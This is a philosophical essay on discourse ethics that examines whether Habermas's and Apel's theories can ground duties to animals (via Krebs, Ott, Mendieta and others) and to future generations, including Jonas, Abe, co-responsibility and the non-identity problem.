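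Patzig argued for the same conviction roughly as follows. Everyone wants to avoid pain and demands that others not inflict it needlessly. Anyone who makes this demand has to respect it when others make it, so a norm against inflicting pain holds among people. But dogs feel pain too, so it would be arbitrary to apply the norm only to our own species.

Habermas calls the last step a non sequitur. He thinks the norm binds you and me because each of us can demand that the other keep it. A dog can't make that kind of demand on me, and it owes me nothing. If the norm gets its force from mutual demands, it can't bind us without them just because the dog's pain resembles ours.

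Habermas is right that Patzig needs another premise, namely that we make the demand because of what pain is like for whoever feels it. But that premise is plausible. If a porter runs a trolley over my foot, I may resent his carelessness, but I would want him to stop even if I had never thought about what we may demand of each other. Habermas's objection would also count against protecting newborns, who make no demands and owe nothing. Yet he gives them full protection because they are born among people who can talk to them. So even in his theory, mutual demands can't be the only source of obligation.

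### How animals come to have a claim on us

Habermas thinks morality mainly protects socio-personal integrity, the identity that a person gains and can lose through relations with others. Animals lack this, so he doesn't simply say that morality protects whatever can be hurt. Krebs uses examples to distinguish it from bodily integrity, which covers sensations such as pain and feelings such as fear and boredom that humans share with many animals. A rape victim's humiliation injures socio-personal integrity, as do broken promises and unfair treatment. The two are connected in humans because we expect others to respect our bodies, so a nurse who handles a patient roughly both hurts and slights him. A mouse in a trap suffers, but it doesn't resent whoever set the trap.

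Habermas has a moral intuition that covers every creature capable of suffering, but his account of morality is designed for persons. He tries to connect the two through interaction. On his account, morality guards against the harm that people can do one another whenever they interact. Some animals also interact with us. A dog on a hospital ward, for example, comes when a patient calls it, leans against her bed, and backs away from a man who shouts. The patient addresses the dog and it responds, so she treats it as a "you" rather than observing it as she might a plant, although it can't play that part completely. The dog is vulnerable to her in much the same way as a child would be, and it can't protect itself by making a claim.

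Habermas concludes that humans have a fiduciary responsibility for such animals. Like trustees managing money for someone who can't, they must look after claims that the animals can't raise. He calls this responsibility quasi-moral because it resembles a moral duty but doesn't rest on mutual recognition between equals. It can still be demanding, since the law often holds trustees to stricter standards than people who deal with each other as equals.

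Mendieta goes further and reads Habermas as granting animals a dignity of their own. He says that protecting something for its own sake is what we call respecting dignity in the human case. This reading seems too generous to animals, since Habermas separates bodily from personal integrity to keep animals' claims in a different class from ours.

The argument explains some duties well. Someone who takes in a dog owes it food and company that she doesn't owe a fox, and abandoning it is a kind of betrayal. But these duties depend on an existing relationship with the animal, whereas Habermas started from the intuition that nobody may be cruel to any creature that can suffer.

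### Killing, distance and plants

It isn't clear that our quasi-moral responsibility to animals, as Habermas calls it, forbids killing them. Someone who beats a hospital's ward dog abuses a relationship in which the dog depends on her. If a vet painlessly puts the dog to sleep because the hospital no longer wants it, the relationship ends and the dog feels nothing. Habermas says this responsibility reaches its limit where humans confront animals as members of one species confronting members of another. This presumably covers slaughter, but it doesn't explain how a farmer who talks to a pig in the morning can set that relationship aside to slaughter it in the afternoon. A person may not set aside his relationship with a neighbour by deciding to regard her only as a member of a rival tribe.

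Habermas seems uneasy that the restraint people owe animals does not protect their lives. He does not rule out that vegetarians have a moral sensibility that will prove correct under more favourable social circumstances. People would then regard animals as possible partners in interaction in every situation, and the restraint owed to them would include not killing them.

If being a possible partner in interaction would protect a hen's life in better circumstances, as this concession implies, it should count for something now. A hen on a conveyor belt is a possible partner even if nobody has ever addressed her, and her ability to respond to people doesn't depend on social conditions. Circumstances can still excuse killing her, as when a family would otherwise starve. A hospital that could serve lentils doesn't have that excuse, so perhaps the favourable circumstances already exist there.

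The responsibility also fades with distance, so the forest monkey in the earlier example would, oddly, gain standing by being caught. Farming can produce the opposite result. A farmer who feeds his hens by hand deals with them daily. If he installs machines to deliver the feed and collect the eggs, his dealings with them may shrink to removing the dead birds. His responsibility would then shrink, although the hens are probably worse off. A defender of Habermas can reply that the farmer put the hens there and can't escape a responsibility by neglecting it, any more than a father can by ceasing to visit his children. That is a good reply for animals that humans breed and confine, but it doesn't apply to the fish.

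Habermas gives plants and species no moral protection in their own right, because a plant can't respond when someone addresses it and nobody can meet a species. He offers two other kinds of reason for protecting them. The first is ethical in his special sense. For him, moral questions are about what everyone owes to everyone, while ethical questions are about how we want to live, including what sort of life on this planet we want and what place other species have in it. The second is aesthetic. Someone walking through an old forest may feel that it is inviolable, and not just pleasant to have nearby.

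These are sensible reasons for a nature reserve, but they depend on what people value. A logging company whose directors want a different sort of life and feel nothing in forests would violate no duty to the trees by felling them. Many people will accept that about trees, but the same view implies that if a company wiped out the last few hundred animals of a rare species, the only moral complaint would concern its treatment of each animal. The loss of the species would add only an ethical or aesthetic complaint.

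### Krebs on suffering without communication

Krebs thinks Habermas's argument fails by its own standard. Habermas wanted to do justice to the intuition that animal suffering matters, but his argument makes moral status depend on the ability to communicate with us. Krebs asks why that ability should make the difference, and what happens to animals that suffer but lack it.

She also anticipates the reply that there is no suffering without communication, because we couldn't know that an animal suffers unless it communicated this to us. She answers that crying out for help is different from being in pain. We recognise pain from signs such as trembling, groaning and attempts to get away from its source, whether or not the animal means to communicate. She is surely right. The reply rests on a confusion between suffering and our evidence for it, and an injured animal that hides and keeps still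 to avoid predators gives hardly any evidence of its suffering.

Habermas could better defend his view by arguing that cruelty is itself a way of interacting with an animal. A boy who torments a hedgehog interacts with it, so perhaps his duty not to be cruel begins at that moment, which would preserve the intuition. But this works only if "interaction" is defined very broadly. If it includes setting a mousetrap and leaving the room, it covers everything we do that affects an animal, and then the animal's suffering explains the duty, not the interaction. If it keeps the narrower meaning, in which someone is addressed and responds, the mouse is again unprotected.

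This objection succeeds. Habermas's account can still explain the extra duties we have to animals that live with us, but the basic duty not to torment them needs another source.

### Whether we only ever manipulate animals

Krebs's next objection uses Habermas's own distinction between strategic and communicative action. People act strategically when they use words or signals to get others to do what they want, and communicatively when they try to reach an understanding that others are free to refuse. A farmer who rattles a bucket to bring in his hens is acting strategically. Krebs suspects that most or all of our dealings with domestic animals are like this, and says that no moral duties or rights follow from them.

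If we really communicated with an animal, she continues, we would feel obliged to justify ourselves to it, because it would expect this of us and resent being treated as a mere object. Such an animal would have socio-personal integrity, not just something analogous to it, so we would owe it full moral respect. In either case, there is no room for a merely quasi-moral responsibility.

But much of what people do with animals fits neither description. A patient who scratches the dog's ears is neither trying to make it do anything nor justifying herself to it. Parents spend a lot of time with a baby in the same way, and it would be strange to call that manipulation. Habermas's idea of a partner who only partly fills the role of "you" describes these cases quite well, so the objection doesn't work against his account of pets.

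Habermas bases our duties to animals on our communicative interaction with them. The people who run an egg farm have few dealings with the hens, and those are almost entirely strategic. His argument therefore gives the clearest protection to animals whose owners are already fond of them, and the least to those whose owners have a financial reason to ignore them.

Krebs suggests that Habermas would have done better to say that bodily integrity shades into socio-personal integrity among animals, and that we should respect animals that have the beginnings of the latter. Habermas instead repeatedly denied that animals have personal integrity. Krebs's suggestion is attractive for dogs, because a dog that waits for weeks at the gate for an owner who has left seems to have lost more than food and warmth. But as Krebs says, it would not help an animal that suffers and lacks even the beginnings of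 socio-personal integrity.

### Whether agreement leaves room for suffering

Krebs thinks Habermas's principle of consensus prevents him from broadening his account of what morality is for to cover the protection of bodies as such, including those of mice. As in her complaint about advocates, she objects that under his theory a norm's validity depends on what people could accept, not on what is good for them. If mousetraps are forbidden because they are bad for mice, the norm protects something good without requiring anyone's acceptance. Krebs concludes that discourse ethics can't include such a norm without giving up its central idea.

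But the principle concerns how people justify norms and doesn't restrict what they may care about. A committee might, for example, discuss a rule that hens must have room to spread their wings. One member argues that tight cages are bad for the hens. The others ask what the change would cost and who would pay, and in the end all find her reason convincing. Everyone who can argue has then accepted the norm for the hens' sake, and discourse ethics gives no reason to call it invalid.

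If the others had shrugged instead, they would have broken no rule of argument, and this part of Krebs's objection still holds. As with the monkeys in the drug trials, the participants have to bring to the discussion the premise that suffering matters.

The loss would be more serious if the theory did not already contain such premises. But Krebs herself mentions the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's argument that procedural theories like this one rest on the value of autonomy. If the procedure can depend on one value, adding a second needn't destroy it. Krebs prefers a different route, through Kant's instruction to treat others as ends in themselves. She thinks this may mean valuing every aspect of their good lives, bodily as well as personal, in which case it could include animals. This view isn't part of discourse ethics, but people who hold it could argue for it in a practical discourse.

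### Ott's four levels

Ott once hoped to interpret cries of pain as a "no" to a norm, and he even wanted to extend this interpretation to all living things and whole ecosystems. In 2015 he used a less demanding criterion for animals, the ability to communicate, under which their sounds don't have to be answers to anything.

He distinguishes four levels of communication, each of which includes the ones before it:

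1. Transmitting information.
2. Communicating by voice, including gestures combined with sounds.
3. Speaking a language, which includes such acts as promising, asking and warning.
4. Arguing, in which speakers challenge and defend validity claims.

Plants reach only the first level. They give off chemicals that other plants react to, sometimes plants of a different species. Ott compares this to a door that opens when someone holds up an electronic card. Neither plant needs to know that the other exists, so he doesn't think they communicate *with* each other. He also denies that plants have moral worth of their own, and adds that denying it can be a way of taking them seriously as plants, instead of treating them as slow animals.

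Many animals reach the second level. Some monkeys have different alarm calls for snakes and eagles, and dolphins identify members of their group by individual sounds that work rather like names. Ott sees no sign that animals reach the fourth level in nature, or the third in its full sense, although people have taught some apes a simple sign language. He notes that humans drop back to the second level when they scream and shake their fists at each other, and sometimes during lovemaking.

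This scheme removes much of the suspicion between defenders of animals and defenders of language. Someone can be impressed by what dolphins do without denying that arguing is a different ability. But Ott still has to explain why moral consideration should start at the second level. He gives three reasons, which vary in quality.

Ott's historical argument is that human language could develop only out of vocal communication, so animals unintentionally prepared the way for us. He recognizes that a necessary condition needn't have moral worth, since oxygen was necessary too, but he thinks that forerunners deserve credit for what they made possible. The argument is weak because the hens and dogs alive today aren't our ancestors, and gratitude towards an ancestor wouldn't show how to treat its distant relatives.

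He also points to partnerships between humans and animals such as dogs, horses and dolphins. If some members of a species can communicate with people, then all its members are potential partners, and it would be odd to give moral worth to dogs and cats but not to wolves and tigers. This improves on Habermas, because the hens' claim would no longer depend on whether the farmer ever talks to them. Habermas also moved from actual to possible partners, but only on behalf of vegetarians and only for better times.

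Ott's most persuasive reason concerns sounds that express and communicate feeling at once, such as cries of pain or pleasure. But the moral importance seems to come entirely from the feeling, and the cry matters because it is evidence of that feeling. If one hen with a broken leg cries out and another with the same injury is too weak to make a sound, both are in pain, and nobody would treat the second hen's leg as less urgent.

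Ott compares three criteria for moral worth: being able to feel, having interests, and being able to communicate. In their stricter versions, all three pick out the vertebrates, with the "telling exception" of fish, which don't communicate by voice. In fact some fish grunt or drum, but it would be absurd to owe them more for that reason. Ott can avoid this absurdity because he allows several criteria, so a fish can also qualify through its feelings and interests. He says the consciousness of fish deserves a close look. But then communication never determines whether a vertebrate qualifies, since any that qualify by communicating also qualify on other grounds.

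Appealing to animals' calls and gestures may still be useful, because they are among the best evidence an advocate has of what an animal needs. The appeal also lets Ott address followers of Habermas in terms they already accept.

Ott gives people a higher moral status than animals. Beings that can act on reasons have dignity and rights, and dignity limits how far others may use them as instruments. Vertebrates have moral worth, so people have direct duties towards them. Ott thinks it reasonable but not compulsory to give moral consideration to beings that meet only a weaker version of a criterion for it, such as bees, oysters and plants. It isn't obvious whether moral worth without dignity would protect a laboratory monkey from all drug trials or only from careless ones.

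### Hendlin and Ott on Habermas's restraint

Yogi Hendlin and Ott (2016), in *Habermas on Nature*, argue that Habermas could have given nonhuman life more moral consideration without changing the core of his theory. His early work limited our relations with nature to using it, but they find signs throughout his writings that he thought nonhuman life deserved such consideration. Ott later summarised their view that Habermas wavers between strong intuitions in favour of nature and an unfounded theoretical reluctance to act on them.

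One proposal moves the line between humans and other animals from communication to discourse. Animals would then count as able to communicate, with one another and perhaps with us, and this would earn them moral consideration. Only humans would argue, so the rules for justifying norms would stay the same. In Skirbekk's terms, animals would become moral subjects without becoming moral discussants.

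Part of the dispute is factual. Habermas follows the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that chimpanzees hunting in a group each keep to their own point of view and don't share an understanding of what they are doing together. Hendlin and Ott reply that the evidence can be interpreted in other ways. The answer affects whether we should say chimpanzees coordinate as we do, but it matters much less for how we should treat them, since a chimpanzee that hunts entirely for itself can still suffer in a cage.

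Habermas thought communication had moral significance because a speaker makes validity claims, which give the hearer a right to ask for reasons. A barking dog doesn't give anyone that right. If a dog deserves moral consideration because it communicates, there must be some other reason why communication matters, and Hendlin and Ott's new boundary doesn't supply one. So Habermas had some ground for his restraint, since his theory of communication doesn't lead to duties towards animals as it does towards people who argue. But it doesn't follow that we have no such duties, and his own intuition about cruelty suggests that we do.

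### Animal rights as something we legislate

Mendieta looks for duties to animals in Habermas's theory of law, where the question of who can communicate seems less important. Habermas holds in *Between Facts and Norms* that law lets strangers have reliable obligations of mutual respect. A stranger can respect my legal rights without knowing or liking me, because the law settles what she owes me and enforces it. Mendieta thinks rights can do the same for animals.

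He refuses to base these rights on reason, language or even the capacity to suffer, which the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had thought decisive. He says any such criterion includes or excludes other beings according to what they share with us. He thinks people invented rights to force themselves to protect whatever is alien, vulnerable and speechless. Since we see that animals are vulnerable, as we are, and that they are members of our community "even if unwittingly", he argues that we can decide to legislate on their behalf without first settling what kind of beings they are.

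This is the most practical of the proposals. Under it, a hen could have a real right to space without being able to claim it, just as a newborn has legal rights it cannot claim. It also protects her from people who feel nothing for her, whereas the responsibility Habermas describes is clearest where people already have a relationship with the animal.

Mendieta's argument is less successful at showing why a hen should have a right. He calls the will to legislate gratuitous, which suggests that legislators who didn't share it would be making no mistake. The democratic principle he quotes from Habermas makes a statute legitimate if all citizens can assent to it, and hens aren't citizens, so their interests enter only if citizens choose to consider them. Vulnerability also draws a line between beings who count and those who don't, although Mendieta wants to avoid such lines. If being vulnerable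 means being open to damage, a lawn is vulnerable, and requiring membership of our community seems to leave out a fish in the open sea. His history is doubtful too, given Schelkshorn's point that excluded people have often had to struggle for their rights.

Mendieta could reply that legislators who ignore the vulnerability of animals are failing to see something, and he does speak of a "moral insight" behind our laws. In that case, the insight justifies the rights and the legislation puts them into effect. He would then need to explain what the insight is, and suffering is the obvious candidate, though he is reluctant to rely on it.

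In *Challenging Habermas' Practical Discourse to Justify the Rights of Animals*, Nowak, Ciereszko and colleagues (2022) first ask whether animals earn rights through features of their agency, or whether we should recognise them unconditionally because they are always present in the human world and endangered by it. They then revise and extend the principle of universalisation so that discussions offer the best opportunity to speak for animal rights and agree on them as a new social norm.

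The second of their two grounds covers more animals than Habermas's interaction does. A trawler endangers a fish even though the fish doesn't respond to anyone on board. The revised discussion is harder to defend, because a procedure designed to favour one conclusion can't also be the reason for believing it. The hospital committee had the same problem when its terms of reference decided in advance who was affected. The design makes better sense as compensation. All the participants have human interests and many eat meat, so extra time and skilled speakers for the animals' side might only bring the discussion closer to fairness. Whether that is enough would depend on whether the participants could still decide against the animals' side. The citizen panels that von Essen and Allen suggested for testing animal advocates at least leave the verdict open.

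### A dog, a hen and a fish

The proposals agree more about the dog than about the other two animals. Some proposals cover these animals only in general terms, so the table gives what each proposal most plausibly implies.

| | The ward dog | A battery hen | A wild fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas | Protected from cruelty, less clearly from killing | Little protection unless her confinement counts as an interaction | Almost none |
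| Krebs, who wants suffering to count | Protected | Protected | Protected if it suffers |
| Ott | Has moral worth | Has moral worth | Has moral worth, but not through communication |
| Hendlin and Ott | Deserves consideration | Probably deserves it | Unclear |
| Mendieta | Could have legal rights | Could have legal rights | Perhaps |
| Nowak and colleagues | Could have rights | Could have rights | Perhaps, since fishing endangers it |

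Suppose the dog becomes too old to visit patients. By Habermas's argument, the hospital should find it a comfortable home, because it has depended on the staff for years and they are responsible for it as trustees. If nobody wants the dog, the argument doesn't settle whether a painless injection would wrong it. Krebs's emphasis on suffering doesn't settle this either, because the dog can lose the rest of a pleasant life without suffering, and a view that gives weight only to pain and distress doesn't count that loss. Ott's appeal to interests might account for it better, since the dog presumably has an interest in more walks.

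The question in the hen's case is what the hospital may do when it buys eggs. Under Habermas's argument, a purchasing manager who has never seen a hen can say that he has no dealings with any. Krebs would reply, more convincingly, that the cage hurts the hen whoever is responsible for it. The manager's order pays for the cage, even though he isn't cruel in the way the boy with the hedgehog is. A practical discourse about the order could establish what cages do to hens and what better eggs would cost the patients, but the participants might still disagree about how to weigh the hens' distress against that cost.

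Most of the uncertainty about the fish is over whether they feel anything. If they don't, the kitchen staff have only the usual reasons to care about them, such as keeping up the stock. If they do, a fish that suffocates on deck suffers, and its suffering should count even though it makes no sound the crew would notice. Zoologists have to find out which is true, and the kitchen staff can't settle it by agreeing. Meanwhile they have to order something, and they could reasonably ask the supplier how the fish are killed. A quicker method spares the fish a good deal of suffering if they can feel, and little is lost if they can't.

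## Future generations

A woman born in 2150 will probably be able to argue as well as anyone alive now, unlike a wild fish or a man who has never used language. The only reason she can't join today's discussions of energy policy is that she doesn't exist yet, and we will be dead by the time she can object to our decisions.

Future people should be the easiest case for discourse ethics, but they raise two separate questions. One is whether there should be any people in 2150, and the other is how we should treat those who will exist then. A person can believe that we owe justice to whoever comes after us and still see nothing wrong with everyone deciding to have no children, or can want humanity to last for a million years and care very little what those years are like.

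### Apel's two goals

According to Apel, everyone who argues presupposes an unlimited communication community, which has no limit in time. If a minister tells parliament that it is safe to bury nuclear waste under a mountain, she claims that her statement would survive the objections of anyone who examined the matter, including a geologist born two centuries later with better instruments. Apel (1996), in *Uniwersalistyczna etyka współodpowiedzialności* ("A Universalist Ethics of Co-Responsibility"), says that speakers have to address their actual audience as if it already represented the unlimited community.

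In his 1973 paper, Apel drew two goals from this. In everything they do, people should try to secure the survival of humanity as the real communication community, and to realise the ideal community within the real one. The first goal is necessary for the second, because nobody can argue if nobody is alive, and the second is the reason to pursue the first.

Apel explains in *Die Situation des Menschen als ethisches Problem* ("The Human Situation as an Ethical Problem," 1982) that nature doesn't set our goals. He takes up the biologists' idea that natural selection makes animals behave as if they were following a strategy for multiplying their genes. Human beings, however, can choose the goals of their strategies. They can aim for the survival of the species or, as racist governments have done, the spread of their own relatives, or they can reject both aims. He worried most about a willingness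 to gamble with the survival of future generations for one's own comfort. Since biology doesn't rule this out, he needed an ethical argument against it.

It isn't clear that Apel found a contradiction. Suppose the last woman on earth tests a well and writes on the wall that the water is poisoned. She claims that this is true and that anybody who tested the water would agree. Nobody ever will, but she doesn't contradict herself, because her claim is about what other people would find if there were any. Apel says that arguers only anticipate the ideal community, which doesn't exist in the real world, so it is hard to see why its members have to exist later.

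A second case is more awkward for him because the problem comes from his own theory. Suppose that everyone alive agrees, after a fair and patient discussion, to have no more children. They have considered how lonely the last few people will be, and accept it. Since the norm will affect nobody else, it seems valid by (D), although following it would end the real communication community.

Apel had a reply, because he did not share Habermas's view that the discourse principle is morally neutral. Von Schomberg explains in *In Memory of Karl-Otto Apel* that, for Apel, the principle already requires that there be discourse, so people may not withdraw from it whenever they like. If that is right, no agreement can permit what the childless generation has agreed to. But people who withdraw from an argument usually leave someone with an unanswered objection, and the childless generation leaves no one.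 Apel's argument does show that the minister can't dismiss the geologist's objection just because he will make it in two hundred years, since she has claimed that her statement would survive it. But it gives her much less reason to make sure that there will be geologists.

### Jonas and the priority of survival

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought human survival had to come first. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that technology had given humans the power to end human life, which older ethical theories had never had to consider. He told people to act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life.

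Jonas saw that the usual reasons for duties don't apply to future people, who can't do anything for us and, because they don't exist yet, have no rights to claim. An essay in Philosophy World Democracy quotes his conclusion that the foundation of responsibility must be "independent of any idea of a right", and so of reciprocity too. His model was the newborn, whose mere breathing, he thought, obliges the adults around it to look after it. He also argued that beings who can be responsible must ensure that there will be others who can.

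That last argument looks much like Apel's, with responsibility in place of argument, and it has the same weakness. A fire brigade is responsible for putting out fires, but it has no duty to ensure that there will always be fire brigades, unless there will also be fires. Jonas could fall back on his belief that human existence is good in itself and that people can see this. Apel wanted to avoid such metaphysics, because argument can't convince someone who doesn't see that human existence is good.

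Apel and Jonas also disagreed about what responsibility is for. Apel described *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future* (1987) as an attempt to come to terms with Jonas. In the title of another essay from those years, he asked whether responsibility now means only preservation and self-restraint, or still includes liberation. He accepted the need for preservation but denied that it was enough.

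In 1982 Apel mentioned an economist's advice that rich countries should let people in the poorest ones starve to restore the balance of an overcrowded planet, though he admitted that he might not have reported it correctly. Such a policy might conceivably make the survival of the species more likely, but the starving people belong to the real communication community and would have very good grounds to object. Jonas would have rejected the policy too, since he wanted genuine human life to continue and not just human bodies. But he also considered whether a well-meaning autocracy might be better than a democracy at imposing the sacrifices that survival requires. For Apel, such a government would pursue survival by damaging his second goal, which was to bring the real communication community closer to the ideal one.

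Apel couldn't simply forbid strategic action, because he knew that people who rely on fair discussion while others cheat can bring disaster on those they are responsible for. He therefore added what he called part B of discourse ethics, for a world in which people can't yet count on one another to follow the ideal rules. Its first principle is that people should rely on discussion as far as the risks allow, and act strategically only as far as their responsibility for the foreseeable consequences requires. The second is that their strategic actions should also help to change society so that discussion can settle more conflicts in future. Any departure from the ideal rules must also be one that members of the ideal community could agree to if they understood the situation.

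Part B can allow a government to ration electricity without consulting anybody during an energy emergency, when consultation would take months and the grid will fail in a week. It can't allow the government to ban newspapers from discussing the rationing, or to keep its emergency powers after the grid has recovered. Noronha, in a dissertation on Apel, describes this responsibility towards history as maintaining or transforming the social conditions under which people can expect one another to share responsibility. Jonas cared mostly about maintaining those conditions.

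Still, the two goals don't settle how much unfairness a given reduction in the risk of extinction would justify. Because everything else depends on survival, a government official who wants to silence critics can always say that survival is at stake. Critics alive today can ask him for evidence, but the people of 2150 can't, even though they have the most to lose if he is wrong about the danger or the remedy.

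### Abe on why it falls to us

In *Apel and Locke on our Duty to Future Generations*, Hiroshi Abe (2017) asks why we owe anything to people whose lives won't overlap with ours. He first considers why human beings should continue to exist, and critically examines Apel's argument for survival by the standards of Apel's own discourse ethics. This leads him to ask why, even if humanity ought to continue, the duty falls on this particular generation and no other.

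Abe looks for the answer in John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* and the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic. He concludes that we are responsible *for* future people insofar as we are responsible *to* past generations, who handed this responsibility down to us. A later chapter in *Double Intergenerational Responsibility* (Abe, Fritsch and Wenning 2024) goes further and argues that responsibilities towards the future and the past require each other.

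We can be responsible for one person and answer to another. A babysitter is responsible for a child, but she answers to the parents, who can ask her why he went to bed at midnight. Similarly, Locke says that parents must preserve, nourish and educate their children, and that they are accountable for them to God, whose workmanship the children are. Most accounts of our duty to the future don't identify anyone to whom we are accountable in this way. If nobody is born in 2150, no one is wronged by not existing, so the duty to ensure that there are people then can't be owed to those people. Abe can say that it is owed to our predecessors.

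Past generations can't give us a duty to our descendants simply by wanting us to have one. Someone who inherits a house can refuse it, and someone whose grandfather asked him to carry on a family feud should refuse. We need to know that what our predecessors wanted was worth doing, and once we know that, it may be enough to motivate us without their request. The first generation to care about its descendants also had no predecessors to hand down the task, so it must have had some other reason, which would presumably be as good a reason for us.

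Abe's view becomes more plausible if we think of benefits rather than orders. A patient may owe her life to a hospital that people long dead built and paid for. She can't repay them, but she can help keep the hospital going, and it would be shabby to use it all her life and then sell the site. This gives us a reason to pass things on that doesn't depend on what future people will do for us. This reason is weaker for people who have received very little. Someone whose grandparents left her a poisoned river has more reason to clean it up for her children's sake than out of loyalty to whoever poisoned it.

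Abe's second question, "Why us?", may also not need such a long answer. The duty is ours because we are here now, just as the person standing by a pond has to pull out a drowning child. Nobody born in 2150 can stop us from emitting carbon dioxide. But a later and perhaps richer generation may be able to share the cost, and then it matters how much each generation owes. It is therefore fair to ask why we should pay, though that question is a poor excuse for doing nothing.

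### Co-responsibility

No single person caused the ecological crisis, so each of us can easily deny responsibility for it. A power station engineer can say she only kept the turbines running, and her employer can say he only sold people what they wanted to buy. Apel calls our shared responsibility for what we do together "co-responsibility", and he thinks ordinary ideas of responsibility fail to capture it for three reasons.

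The first is distance. Our actions reach people we never meet, and we find it hard to imagine what happens to them. Apel remarks that it wasn't so difficult to picture what an atomic bomb would do to a city's inhabitants. It is much harder to picture the effects of factory emissions, and harder still to picture what buying ordinary goods does to people in poor countries. He was writing about distance in space at least as much as in time, but people who don't exist yet are the hardest to imagine.

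We also need experts to work out what we owe future generations, and experts disagree. Kant could say that ordinary people always know what duty requires, but they don't know how long a waste container will resist corrosion. When Apel tried to judge the debts of poor countries, he found at least four rival theories of development, each with its own account of who was to blame.

The last reason is that no single person brings about the result. Von Schomberg notes that people are usually held responsible for consequences only if they can direct their actions and reasonably foresee the results. Neither condition holds for the effects of a whole economy. Modern work makes this worse because people hold many narrow roles and move between them, so responsibility attaches to the role rather than the person.

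One conservative response is to deny responsibility for future generations. Apel quotes the sociologist Arnold Gehlen, for whom responsibility makes sense only where somebody will hold you to account, as voters do with politicians, the market with manufacturers, and bosses with workers. Future generations will never be in a position to do this. A newspaper review of Jonas's book used Gehlen's idea to dismiss responsibility for the distant future.

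Apel replies that we are also responsible for the institutions that decide which burdens arise. He doesn't think a contract could secure this responsibility, even among living people. A clever egoist does best by secretly breaking the contract while everyone else keeps it, and the threat of police doesn't help if the police are clever egoists too. The problem is worse with future people, who can't sign a contract or retaliate by breaking their side if we break ours.

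Apel looks for a responsibility that comes before any contract, and finds it in argument. He thinks that someone who seriously asks "Why should I feel responsible?" has already accepted equal co-responsibility for the problems that a community of arguers might have to discuss. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* notes that he takes this responsibility to hold between possible participants as well as actual ones. The argument has the same gap as his derivation of morality, since asking a question may commit someone to listening to the answer without committing them to act on it, for example by paying for flood defences.

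Apel says that co-responsibility relieves individuals of excessive burdens, such as saving the climate alone, without letting them shirk their share. In practice, it means taking part in a worldwide network of discussions, conferences and committees that eventually assign specific duties to specific people. He knew that most conferences are really bargaining sessions, but he took some satisfaction that delegates at least have to pretend to argue on behalf of everyone affected.

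That pretence is useful when somebody can expose it. Farmers in Ghana can challenge a delegate who claims that a trade agreement is good for them, but people who will live in 2150 can't challenge him if he claims that it is good for them.

von Schomberg distinguishes three ways of putting Apel's idea into practice. It may call for public debate in which everybody has a duty to join unless they have a good excuse, or for new procedures that connect science with political decisions. Or it may require science, the economy and law to change so that they produce responsible roles themselves. He prefers the third, though he concedes that Apel didn't pursue it. His example of a legal change already made is the precautionary principle in the European Union's treaty. It lets governments act on reasonable concern about harm to health or the environment before scientists are certain. This probably does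 more for future people than another conference would, because it takes effect without anybody present having to remember them.

### Two energy policies and the people they produce

It is misleading to talk of "the people of 2150" as if they were a fixed group, because present choices affect who will be born. The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the difficulty it raises is known as the non-identity problem.

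Suppose a country has to choose between two energy policies. Under Burn, it uses all its cheap coal and gas. Electricity costs little for the next century, and afterwards there are floods and summers too hot for outdoor work. Under Build, it pays for a rapid switch to clean power. People now are somewhat poorer, but people in 2150 are much more comfortable.

Besides changing prices, the two policies lead people to take different jobs in different towns, and so to meet different partners. Even couples who would meet under either policy will have children at different times, and a child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different child. These differences spread, and after a century or so, perhaps nobody who would have been born under one policy would have been born under the other.

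Ines is one of the people born under Burn. Her home town has flooded twice, and on many afternoons she can't go outside, but she enjoys her life and is glad to have it. She can't complain that Build would have been better for her, because under Build she would never have existed. Someone else, say Petra, would have lived instead, and her life would have been better than Ines's.

Under (U), a norm is valid only if everyone affected can accept its consequences and prefer them to those of the known alternatives. The norm that permits Burn affects people alive today and Ines's generation. It doesn't affect Petra, who will never be born if people follow it. People today can accept it because they like cheap electricity, and Ines apparently can too, since she wouldn't exist under the known alternative. The norm that requires Build affects today's people and Petra's generation, and Petra can accept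 it for the same reason that Ines can accept Burn. Each policy leads to the birth of the future people whose acceptance it needs. Only people alive now would be worse off under one policy than under the other, because they have to pay for Build, so (U) seems to favour Burn.

Counting Ines and Petra as affected by both norms doesn't help. Petra would object to Burn because it prevents her existence, and Ines would object to Build because it prevents hers. Every policy prevents the existence of countless people who might have been born, and if each of them had a say, no norm could ever be valid.

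The problem doesn't affect everyone we count as future generations. A girl born today already exists, and she will be in her sixties when the century's worst summers may come. She can say that Burn makes *her* worse off, and (U) gives her objection its normal force. But this doesn't cover people harmed by waste that begins to leak after three hundred years.

One reply is that Ines can reject Burn without wishing that she had never been born. (D) concerns the reasons people could accept as participants in a discussion, which needn't be about their own advantage. A man whose mother was forced into marriage may be glad to be alive, and he can still reject the norm that allowed it. But he can object on his mother's behalf, and Burn wrongs nobody in her position. If Ines has a good reason to reject Burn, we need to be able to say what it is.

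Ines has an objection to Burn if the policy violates a right. If it leaves poison in her drinking water, for example, she can say that nobody may poison other people's water, whatever else the poisoner did for them, just as a man who saves a child's life may not beat her afterwards. This argument gives a definite answer to the worst policies, but it doesn't apply to a policy that leaves Ines with a decent life and only prevents a better life for somebody else.

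Alternatively, "all affected" could refer to positions rather than particular people. A hospital writing next year's visiting rules asks what patients could accept, without knowing who will fall ill. Similarly, we could apply (U) by asking what *whoever is alive in 2150* could accept. Burn fails on this reading, because that person would face floods under Burn and live comfortably under the other policy, which would require a moderate sacrifice from us.

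The hospital's patients, though, exist whichever rule it adopts, so the analogy assumes what is in dispute. Still, Apel's argument gives discourse ethics its own reason to take the second reading. The geologist's evidence counts against the minister's claim about the mountain, and it would count just as much if somebody else had found it. Similarly, the objection "you left everyone in 2150 in dangerous heat to save yourselves a modest sum" doesn't depend on Ines's being worse off than she would have been. Petra, if she existed, could make it on Ines's behalf, and an economist can make it today. Habermas would probably find this uncomfortable, since he insists that nobody can replace an affected person's own yes or no. But a yes or no can't be used to test a policy if it depends on that policy.

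So we can use (U) to choose between Burn and Build if we accept that it compares positions, but not to decide whether there should be people to fill them. If a third policy would leave nobody alive in 2150, there is no position from which anyone could object to it, apart from those of the people who die in the process. (U) is also hard to apply when the policies lead to different numbers of people. If people would have better lives in a population of ten million than in one of ten billion, and we look only at the quality of each position, we will always favour the smaller population. Few people would accept that conclusion without much more argument, which the rules of discussion don't provide.

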